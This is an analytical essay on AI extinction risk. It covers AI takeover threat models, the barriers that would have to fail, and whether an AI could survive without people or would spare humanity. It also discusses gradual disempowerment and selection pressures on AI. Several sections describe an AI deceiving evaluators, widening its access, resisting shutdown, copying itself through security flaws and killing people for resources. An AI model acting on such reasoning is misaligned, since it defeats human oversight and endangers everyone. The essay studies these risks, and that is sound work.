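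But a new method still has to obey physical limits. Russell's example of an unexpected method is removing oxygen from the atmosphere, which holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. People mine and harvest about 100 billion tonnes of material in total each year. An industry that removed oxygen at that rate would take about 6,000 years to remove half. To do it within a decade, an AI would need an industry hundreds of times larger than all of today's, and long before it had built one, it would no longer need a clever way to defeat people.

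The argument also gives no indication of how likely an unknown method is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular AI could cause extinction by some known route. If the known routes fail, there is still some chance, *u*, that it could find another. The total chance that it could succeed is

0.10 + 0.90 × *u*

The total is about 11% if *u* is 1%, and 55% if *u* is 50%. Russell's comparison is a good reason not to set *u* at zero, but it is equally compatible with 1% and 50%. Anyone confident that a superintelligence would find a way to kill everyone needs a further argument about what intelligence can achieve without long experiments, large factories or human help.

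### The barriers that would have to fail

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a series of barriers that would have to fail before a capable AI could cause a permanent catastrophe.

| Barrier | Purpose | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Give the AI acceptable goals | Training produces different ones |
| Evaluation | Find dangerous abilities before people use the system | Testers leave out tools that the system later gets |
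| Containment | Limit what the AI can reach | Operators grant wide access because it is convenient |
| Governance | Keep dangerous systems out of use | A company sees the risk but expects its rivals to go ahead |
| Intervention | Stop harm that has already begun | Parts of the system keep running, or hospitals and power grids depend on it |
| Preservation | Keep people alive through a catastrophe | The harm reaches the last survivors |

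Any barrier that works well enough can stop the sequence, but some dangers bypass one or more barriers. For example, a terrorist could use an AI that is perfectly aligned with its user's wishes.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate a probability, and they warn against treating the barriers as independent. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If an AI is hostile, alignment has already failed, which leaves five barriers. If each has a 50% chance of failing independently, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. Adding a 10% chance that a single cause defeats all five at once raises the total to about 13%.

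A very capable AI could be that single cause. The same skill at deception might help it pass tests, gain wider access and mislead officials who could have stopped it. Preservation is the barrier least exposed to this problem. An AI cannot trick a village without computers into handing over control, and the village will not starve if the banking system fails.

Intervention looks particularly unlikely to work once an AI has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures that a country might take alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, or releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of them was reliable and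 all could do terrible damage. Destroying electronics over a wide area, for instance, would also cut off power and water to the people it was meant to save.

Better protection for power grids and other infrastructure could make such desperate measures unnecessary, but researchers disagree about whether it would stop a superintelligence. One RAND paper was optimistic that it could. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that the benefits would be large if that optimism were justified, because the same defences would also work against a hostile government or company whose AI obeyed it.

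### Could an AI survive without people?

An AI that killed everyone would kill the people who keep it running. Computers need electricity, and power stations need fuel, repairs and staff. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated factories in the world. RAND judged that if an AI released a deadly disease today, the infrastructure the AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

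In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI without this weakness be called "self-sufficient". A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first the systems would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could make room for more copies for a while by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build new power stations.

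An AI could not learn to do these jobs from reading alone. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that much of the knowledge involved is unwritten, and that engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience. An AI could not be confident of replacing them until it had tried, so a cautious one would test its replacements before it killed anyone. People might notice the tests and be warned.

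They might also be running the tests themselves. Companies would make a lot of money by automating mines and chip factories, and would not see this as preparation for an attack. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views Rodriguez summarises, expects enormous pressure to build an economy of robots run by superintelligence, because whoever did it first would gain huge economic and military advantages. An AI that wanted to become self-sufficient could then wait for people to build that economy.

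An AI might not need the whole modern economy if it could run on solar panels and existing chips while a few robots scavenged parts and slowly built more. Or it might attack before it could survive without people, because it overestimated its abilities or did not care about its own survival. In that case billions of people could die, but the AI would probably stop working before it tracked down the most isolated groups. The AI's dependence on people therefore protects much better against extinction than against a global catastrophe.

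### Robots and factories in 2026

In 2026 Cotra debated when AI could become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is about 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

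Manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but Cotra and Lee agree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up a delicate object without crushing it because they lack the human hand's many touch sensors and precise grip. Their motors also wear out, while a human body can repair itself and work for decades.

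Factories have automated a great deal without humanoid robots, because it is usually cheaper to bolt a simple machine to the floor and hire someone to bring it parts. Lee expects this to continue, with machines doing 95–99% of many jobs and people doing the rest. That would make workers far more productive, but it would not make an AI self-sufficient, because the remaining tasks are spread all over the world. If a machine breaks down at a mine in Chile, someone in Chile has to fix it.

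Nobody has counted how many people AI systems currently depend on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. To see what it would take to replace them, suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double their output every year. They would have built about 20 million by the end of 2036 and 160 million by the end of 2039. Ten doublings in a row would be very fast growth for any physical product. The robots would also replace far fewer people if each one broke after a year or could do only simple tasks.

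Cotra thinks a superintelligence could also direct laboratory research and invent tiny self-copying machines, perhaps based partly on biology, instead of relying on millions of robots. Lee accepts that a very intelligent AI would probably find something eventually, but thinks it could take decades. Their disagreement depends on what a much more intelligent system could discover and how many experiments it would need, and they have almost no evidence about either.

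Lee's doubts about robots matter much more for the ten-year horizon than for the hundred-year one. If he is right, an AI that wanted to survive would almost certainly have to keep many people alive beyond 2036. But even his median estimate for when AI will become self-sufficient is the 2070s, about 50 years before 2126.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control (cited in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. But an AI with those abilities could take control well before it was self-sufficient, because it could persuade or force people to do the physical work. Cotra and Lee both think an AI could in principle run a society through workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions.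 Cotra wondered whether a thousand people might be enough, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

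## Would an AI that took control let people live?

An AI that took control would cause human extinction only if it then did something that killed everyone, but many estimates treat takeover and extinction as one event. Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance that almost all of humanity permanently loses power by 2070. The chance of extinction by this route would also be 5.4% if every such takeover led to extinction, but about 1.4% if only a quarter did.

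Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction would almost certainly follow an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance at about 25% in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). All three agree that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, but they disagree about whether it would have such a reason.

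### How people might die

An AI might kill people to stop them fighting back or building a rival superintelligence. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would be easier than watching them for signs that they were building one. A commenter replied that even several AI guards per person would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources.

The danger from this motive probably depends on how large a lead the AI has. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, wrote that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win, while a very powerful one would gain almost nothing from it. Killing could also backfire on an AI that still needed human allies. Greenblatt pointed out that coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Other commenters answered that coup leaders need people to rule, whereas an AI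 with enough robots would not.

People could also die as a side effect of industry. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI ran its factories on fusion power and doubled energy use every year from today's level, the waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after about 13 years and make the planet roughly 50°C hotter. A single AI in charge of the world could slow down to avoid this. Several rival AIs might not, because getting ahead by a few days could win one of them a much larger share of everything. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

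The third possibility is that the AI has other uses for the things people are made of or depend on. As Yudkowsky put it, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares estimates from memory that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would release about as much energy as the planet gets from ten days of sunlight, and human bodies would account for less than a minute's worth. That would be very little energy for an AI that could collect it in space, though Soares replies that an indifferent AI could take the energy on Earth as well.

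Sunlight would be worth much more. An advanced civilisation might capture it with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and Earth would freeze if the collectors blocked its sunlight.

### The cost of sparing Earth

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth has a radius, *R*, of about 6,400 km and is about 150 million km, *d*, from the Sun. It blocks a disc of area π*R*², while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The share that Earth intercepts is therefore

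π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that does not mean he will send anyone $77.

Keeping people alive without the rest of the planet would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 475 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more, but still a tiny share. An AI could therefore wreck the oceans and climate but keep people alive in shelters, which would still count as survival.

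These fractions describe an AI that already controls the solar system, but at the start, Earth would be nearly everything it had. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book, that the AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the ground into space probes. Holding back would slow the AI down, and the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year.

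Greenblatt agrees that delay is the main drawback for the AI but thinks it would be small. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and building mostly in space would probably delay it by less than a year. Either way, he estimates that the AI would lose around a billionth or less of the resources it could eventually reach. The delay would matter far more to an AI that was impatient or racing a rival.

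Even if keeping people alive took few resources, an AI would do it only if it put some value on human survival, and the kind of value matters. An AI that always set aside a billionth of its resources for people would keep them alive. Another AI might mildly prefer a world with people in it but weigh each use of its resources against every alternative. It would keep people alive only if it valued them more than anything else it could do with that billionth, which might amount to an entire galaxy. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it toward apples.

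Greenblatt replies that people often care in the first way. Even someone devoted to doing as much good as possible probably would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. This is a reasonable account of many people, but the main dispute is whether it would also be true of a superintelligence.

An AI with modest ambitions might also stop expanding long before it needed Earth. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for such an AI. He writes that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another.

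### Would it care even slightly?

An AI may need to care about people only very slightly to let them live. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they doubt exist and many other things. He thinks goals form messily, so an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

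*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might make an AI about as considerate towards us as people would be towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. Anthropic has improved Claude's behaviour on unfamiliar dilemmas, which gives this idea some support, but nobody knows whether such concern would last in a system that could redesign itself.

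Soares thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how humans happened to develop, and that a very different mind would fill in those details differently. An AI might like something about people and still prefer an improved imitation of them. He compares this to people who protect a wilderness but would redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Still, he isn't highly confident that humanity would get no future, and says it might survive in something like a zoo.

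This is a strong objection to assuming that a little kindness from an AI would be enough to give people a good life. It is a weaker argument for near-certain death, because an AI with a strange idea of what is good for people could do terrible things to them and still keep them alive.

### Trade and promises

People might hope to earn their survival by working for the AI. The economic case is Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania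 45.

The law assumes that both countries keep their land and go on existing. An AI that had taken over could compare a person's work with what it could do with the land that feeds them. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would produce about 75 kilowatts on average, enough to run several dozen of today's AI chips. A person would have to be more useful to the AI than all those chips, which looks very unlikely once robots can do physical work. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* points out that a human and an AI playing chess together already do worse than the AI alone.

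People could instead try to make a deal before the takeover, while they could still switch the AI off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that the AI would have no reason to honour the deal afterwards. Two superintelligences might trust each other if each could read the other's code and prove what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has written simple programs that cooperate this way. But people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to tell a sincere promise from a false one.

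### Fear of being judged

One unusual argument is that an AI might spare people in case someone more powerful is watching. David Matolcsi makes a version of this argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity, or a civilisation like it, builds safe superintelligence and spreads across the universe, that civilisation could run many realistic simulations of worlds where an AI takes over. It could then give ten real planets to each simulated AI that leaves its people alone.

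An AI that had just taken over Earth would not know whether it was in one of these tests. Say it wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is in a test and costs it one if it isn't, so it should spare them when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which is true whenever *p* is above about 9%.

Matolcsi describes and answers several objections from Soares. Civilisations that succeed might be too rare to have the resources to reward the AIs of all those that fail, and they might prefer to spend their planets on something else. Soares adds that the AI has no particular reason to think that whoever is simulating it rewards kindness. Matolcsi replies that some people, including him, already want to give such rewards, and that the descendants of a species like humanity are the most likely to simulate a moment like this one.

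A commenter on Greenblatt's post compared the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case God exists. The wager gets much harder if there are many possible gods who want different things. Similarly, aliens or simulators might reward an AI for keeping frozen copies of people, or for keeping people in a zoo. The argument may give an AI a reason for caution, but it depends on beings nobody has observed and on how an AI would reason about them.

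### Horses, ants and conquered peoples

Some writers use people's treatment of less powerful species as a guide to how an AI in control might treat people. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* notes that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, as cars and tractors replaced them. People keep most of the remaining horses because they like them. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that hardly anyone feeds the nearest anthill, even though sugar is cheap.

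The horse comparison is a good answer to the claim that usefulness will protect people. But horse numbers fell partly because owners stopped breeding them, and people have children without an owner's permission. A similar collapse in the human population would require the AI to kill people, take what they needed or discourage them from having children.

Comparisons with conquest are grimmer. European settlers in North America signed treaties with Native American peoples and broke many of them once those peoples could no longer resist. They kept some treaties, and many of the peoples survive today. An AI could be more dangerous than human conquerors, who had to leave the land fit for humans, because it would not need breathable air, farmland or a mild climate. But it could also have less reason to displace people, since settlers wanted the land others lived on, while an AI could eventually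 do most of its work in space.

How well people protect wildlife also depends heavily on cost. They spend more than $100 billion a year on protecting nature, about 0.1% of the world's income, and species still die out because leaving enough habitat alone would cost much more. An AI with the same level of concern could easily save humanity if Greenblatt is right about how few resources that would take. But all these comparisons involve choices made by humans, who evolved to live with one another, so they are poor evidence about a mind with a different origin.

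### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because of trade with other powerful beings. He puts a 20% chance on a small reason not being enough, for example because AIs were racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that people survive the AI's industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly. In the remaining 25% of cases, he expects a large share of people to die, and in most of those cases everyone dies.

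| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths over all takeovers is

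0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on the first number. One commenter thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a small reason to spare people. Using 15% instead of 85% cuts the chance of surviving the industrial expansion to about 12%, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the comments, he gave a 35% chance that an AI would, for its own reasons, care enough to let people live. He was more hopeful about trade, including deals between distant agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction, or something very like it, to about 25%. With his other figures unchanged, the total would be about a third.

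Greenblatt's definitions are broader than the ordinary ones. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains against their will so thoroughly that they become someone else. He also counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so some of his 25% could fall after 2126. If the takeover happened in the early 2030s, even less of the 25% would fall before 2036 unless the AI's industry grew extremely fast. The main danger to human survival in the first few years would then be the struggle for control, which he gives only a 5% chance of killing everyone.

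## Could AGI replace people without killing them?

People could lose their jobs and political power to AI, and eventually die out, even if no AI ever seized control. Each of these losses can happen without the others. A retired teacher has stopped working but still votes. Farmers under an absolute monarch may do most of the country's work but have almost no say in government. A rich, self-governing country could die out because its people had too few children.

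### What an hour of work would be worth

Suppose a company pays an accountant $40 an hour, and an AI system can do the same work for 50 cents of computing. The company will switch to the AI unless the accountant accepts less. Other accountants face the same choice, so competition pushes their wage down towards 50 cents. The wage should stop falling there, because below 50 cents people would be cheaper than the AI.

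Comparative advantage, the principle behind Ricardo's law of trade, gives some reason to think people could still do useful work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce ten legal drafts or two school lessons with an hour of computing, while a person can produce one of either in an hour. A person who teaches a lesson frees half an hour of computing, while one who writes a draft frees only six minutes, so it makes sense for people to teach. The lesson is worth as much as the computing it frees, which is 50 cents if computing costs $1 an hour and $50 if it costs $100.

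Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but their pay may not cover food and rent, because that pay depends on how scarce computing is.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. The amount of any task that gets done is then

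X = L + Q / α

where L is the human labour spent on the task, Q is the computing spent on it, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour.

Some work is a bottleneck, which means the economy cannot keep growing unless it gets more of that work or pays ever higher prices for it. Restrepo gives producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality, literature or craftwork, is supplementary. People value it, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

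People could not keep any bottleneck to themselves, because the supply of human labour is limited and would hold back everything else. Computers therefore end up doing at least some of all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is all the computing in the economy, H is the computing it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers earn the value of the computing they save. Their share of total income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as computing grows. People might still do supplementary work, but the limit on wages would apply there too, because firms would automate the work if its pay rose above the cost of replacing people.

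Replacing people could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, as much as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, the world's computing power would have to grow at least 82,000-fold to match 8.2 billion people. It grew 1,000-fold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, it would grow about 13-fold in ten years and 130 billion-fold in a hundred. Even if it doubled every year, it would grow only about 1,000-fold in ten years.

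On those figures, labour's share of income would collapse well before 2126 but not by 2036. The collapse could come much sooner, though, because a computer does not have to imitate a whole brain to do someone's job. For example, a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any accountant, with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power.

### Would workers be poorer?

A wage of 50 cents an hour would not necessarily mean destitution, because prices would also fall if cheap computing did most of the work of producing what people buy. Restrepo finds that, under his assumptions, workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms as before AGI.

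In a perfectly efficient market, AI can't push total wages below their old level, although some workers could still lose badly. If 1% of workers moved to an island without AI and worked exactly as people used to, they would produce as much as before. If the AI economy had been paying them less than that, their move would raise total output, and somebody in such a market would already have arranged it.

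The argument fails if the islanders need another scarce resource, such as land, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AGI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. He adds that people own the land, just as they own their labour. However, a family that rents its home and has no savings would have only its wages.

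Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, find his conclusion about workers much less certain than he does. He compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could end up worse off than they are now. Historically, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

The transition could also be rough for workers. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. But if computing is plentiful and automating each job depends on a software breakthrough, the few tasks that AI cannot yet do may pay extremely well. When the breakthrough comes, pay for those tasks drops suddenly.

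### What could keep people in work?

Computing may stay expensive. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. One analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

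Another of their examples is already out of date. In 2025 they pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16% and people averaged 62%. They thought matching people on such tasks might take vastly more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

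Customers may also prefer a person to do the work. Hardly anyone would pay to watch a robot win the 100 metres, because human effort is the point of the race. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends very far, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Both examples seem right, so the question is how much of people's spending is more like sport than medicine.

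Even strong demand for human service has to come from customers with money. If wages collapsed, singers and waiters would depend largely on whoever owned the computers. Restrepo suggests taxing the owners' gains to pay everyone an income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either policy could make people without jobs comfortable, if governments adopted it and kept it in place.

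### The evidence so far

AI's ability to do paid work has improved very quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as assessed by judges. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

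That is strong evidence that AI can now do a good deal of work that people sell online, but much weaker evidence that it can do whole jobs. A freelance project comes with a brief and a finished product that someone can judge, whereas a nurse or site manager deals with whatever happens that day. Even the best agent fell short of the professional on most projects.

The effects on employment are less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France similarly found, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had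 not discernibly fallen. Both results would make sense if firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else probably caused at least part of the decline.

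None of these studies shows anything close to the collapse in Restrepo's model, but they might not detect one in advance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified model, adapted from earlier economic work, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages rise at first because automating other tasks makes workers more valuable in the essential tasks that still need people. A better indicator might be labour's share of national income, which has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century.

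### Why economies and governments serve people

On the last page of his paper, Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would miss them. His main concern is people's sense of purpose. The change also matters for workers' power, since a strike works only if employers need the strikers.

The central idea of gradual disempowerment is that AGI could replace people without killing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they could not function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

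| Institution | Why it needs people now | How AI could end that need |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work, and their wages pay for much of what firms sell | AI does the work, and firms increasingly sell to other AI-run firms |
| State | Governments rely on taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI companies provide the taxes, and AI runs the offices and security forces |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that destroys its followers tends to disappear | AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another |

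Oil-rich states give a partial preview. A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. It can also use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But even the harshest of these governments needs people to guard its prisons and drive its tanks, and those people can refuse orders. A government with automated forces would not need their cooperation.

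In one small cultural example, a pattern of behaviour has already spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Users can now easily prompt some unrelated models to behave like Sydney, though the harm has been slight.

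Each step towards disempowerment could be a reasonable choice. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival. An army that waits for human analysts may lose a battle. Students have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI is about to acquire, so there are fewer experts to take the work back later. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

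Institutions might also fail to correct one another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income. That would make up for lost wages, but citizens would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profited from automation could also use their wealth to influence elections and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. Elected politicians might approve laws that AI had written and only AI fully understood. In the absolute case, people would struggle to get necessities or protect their basic freedoms. Relative disempowerment would be particularly easy to miss because most measures of living standards would be improving.

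### Could people vote or fight their way out?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, addresses the objection that these corporations would gradually accumulate humanity's wealth. It argues that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could direct some of the gains to those who lost their jobs.

Norway is an encouraging case. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while putting much of the money into a public fund. Retirees also show that a group can keep a lot of political influence after it stops working. But Norway still needs its citizens to pay taxes and staff the army, and retirees live among workers who expect to retire one day. Neither case shows whether democracy would last if the state no longer needed its citizens.

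Handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system and institutions that can change the arrangement. A city that lets AI run its buses loses little control if it can hire drivers again next year, but much more if nobody remembers how to drive a bus and the AI also advises the council on whether to switch back.

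Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. They describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any ways people notice and push back. Workers can organise, parties can campaign against AI, and countries can adopt it at different speeds. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and fear of AGI could similarly cause upheaval before AGI exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

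This makes it less likely that people would gradually lose power without resisting. They could still end up powerless, since a violent conflict over AI could give governments a reason to automate their armies sooner. People would also have to resist while institutions still needed them, when the danger might look remote and the benefits of AI would be obvious. A general strike in 2030 could stop a country, but one after full automation might go almost unnoticed, and an AI-run police force might break up a protest before it started.

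### Does competition favour AI over people?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a broader reason to expect people to lose ground. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve in Darwin's sense, because they meet the three conditions for natural selection:

- they differ from one another
- new versions resemble earlier ones
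- some kinds spread faster than others

Biology is not essential to any of these conditions. Web browsers also vary, inherit features and compete for users.

Hendrycks expects the process to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends any harm. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival only tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies may copy it. Systems that are harder to switch off will also tend to last longer. AI could go through a huge number of generations within one human generation.

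In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that this confuses two kinds of evolution. Wild animals evolve to look after themselves because nobody chooses which of them will breed. Dogs also meet all three conditions, but breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard.

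Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control. Part of their disagreement is about how close AI is to doing that.

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reopened the argument with *Evolvable AI*, which separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in open environments without that control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought they overstated how near the ecosystem scenario was. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and had exploited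 security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not cause this copying, but think the copying could let uncontrolled evolution begin. They also warn that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault.

The domestication argument is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI. It is a much weaker reason to think people will keep their jobs or influence, because an obedient AI accountant replaces a human one as completely as a selfish AI would. Breeders select for what they want, and a company under pressure from its rivals may want a system that needs as few people as possible. Only an agreement or law that also bound the rivals would remove that pressure.

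### Could displacement end in extinction?

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. The two most obvious routes are that people stop having children and that they lose the resources they need to live.

Birth rates could fall further if AI companions replaced human partners, or if people without work or prospects decided not to have children. But this would be a very slow way to die out. If women worldwide had one child on average, each generation would be slightly less than half the size of the one before. At 30 years per generation, it would take almost 600 years for 8.2 billion people to fall to 5,000.

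Even if births stopped completely, humanity would not go extinct by 2126 unless they stopped very soon. If the last babies were born in 2036, they would be 90 in 2126, and millions of them would probably still be alive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has already disappeared. Births are also unlikely to stop completely while people remain free to choose whether to have children. Some communities, such as the Amish, have large families and avoid much modern technology, so they would make up a growing share of the population as others shrank.

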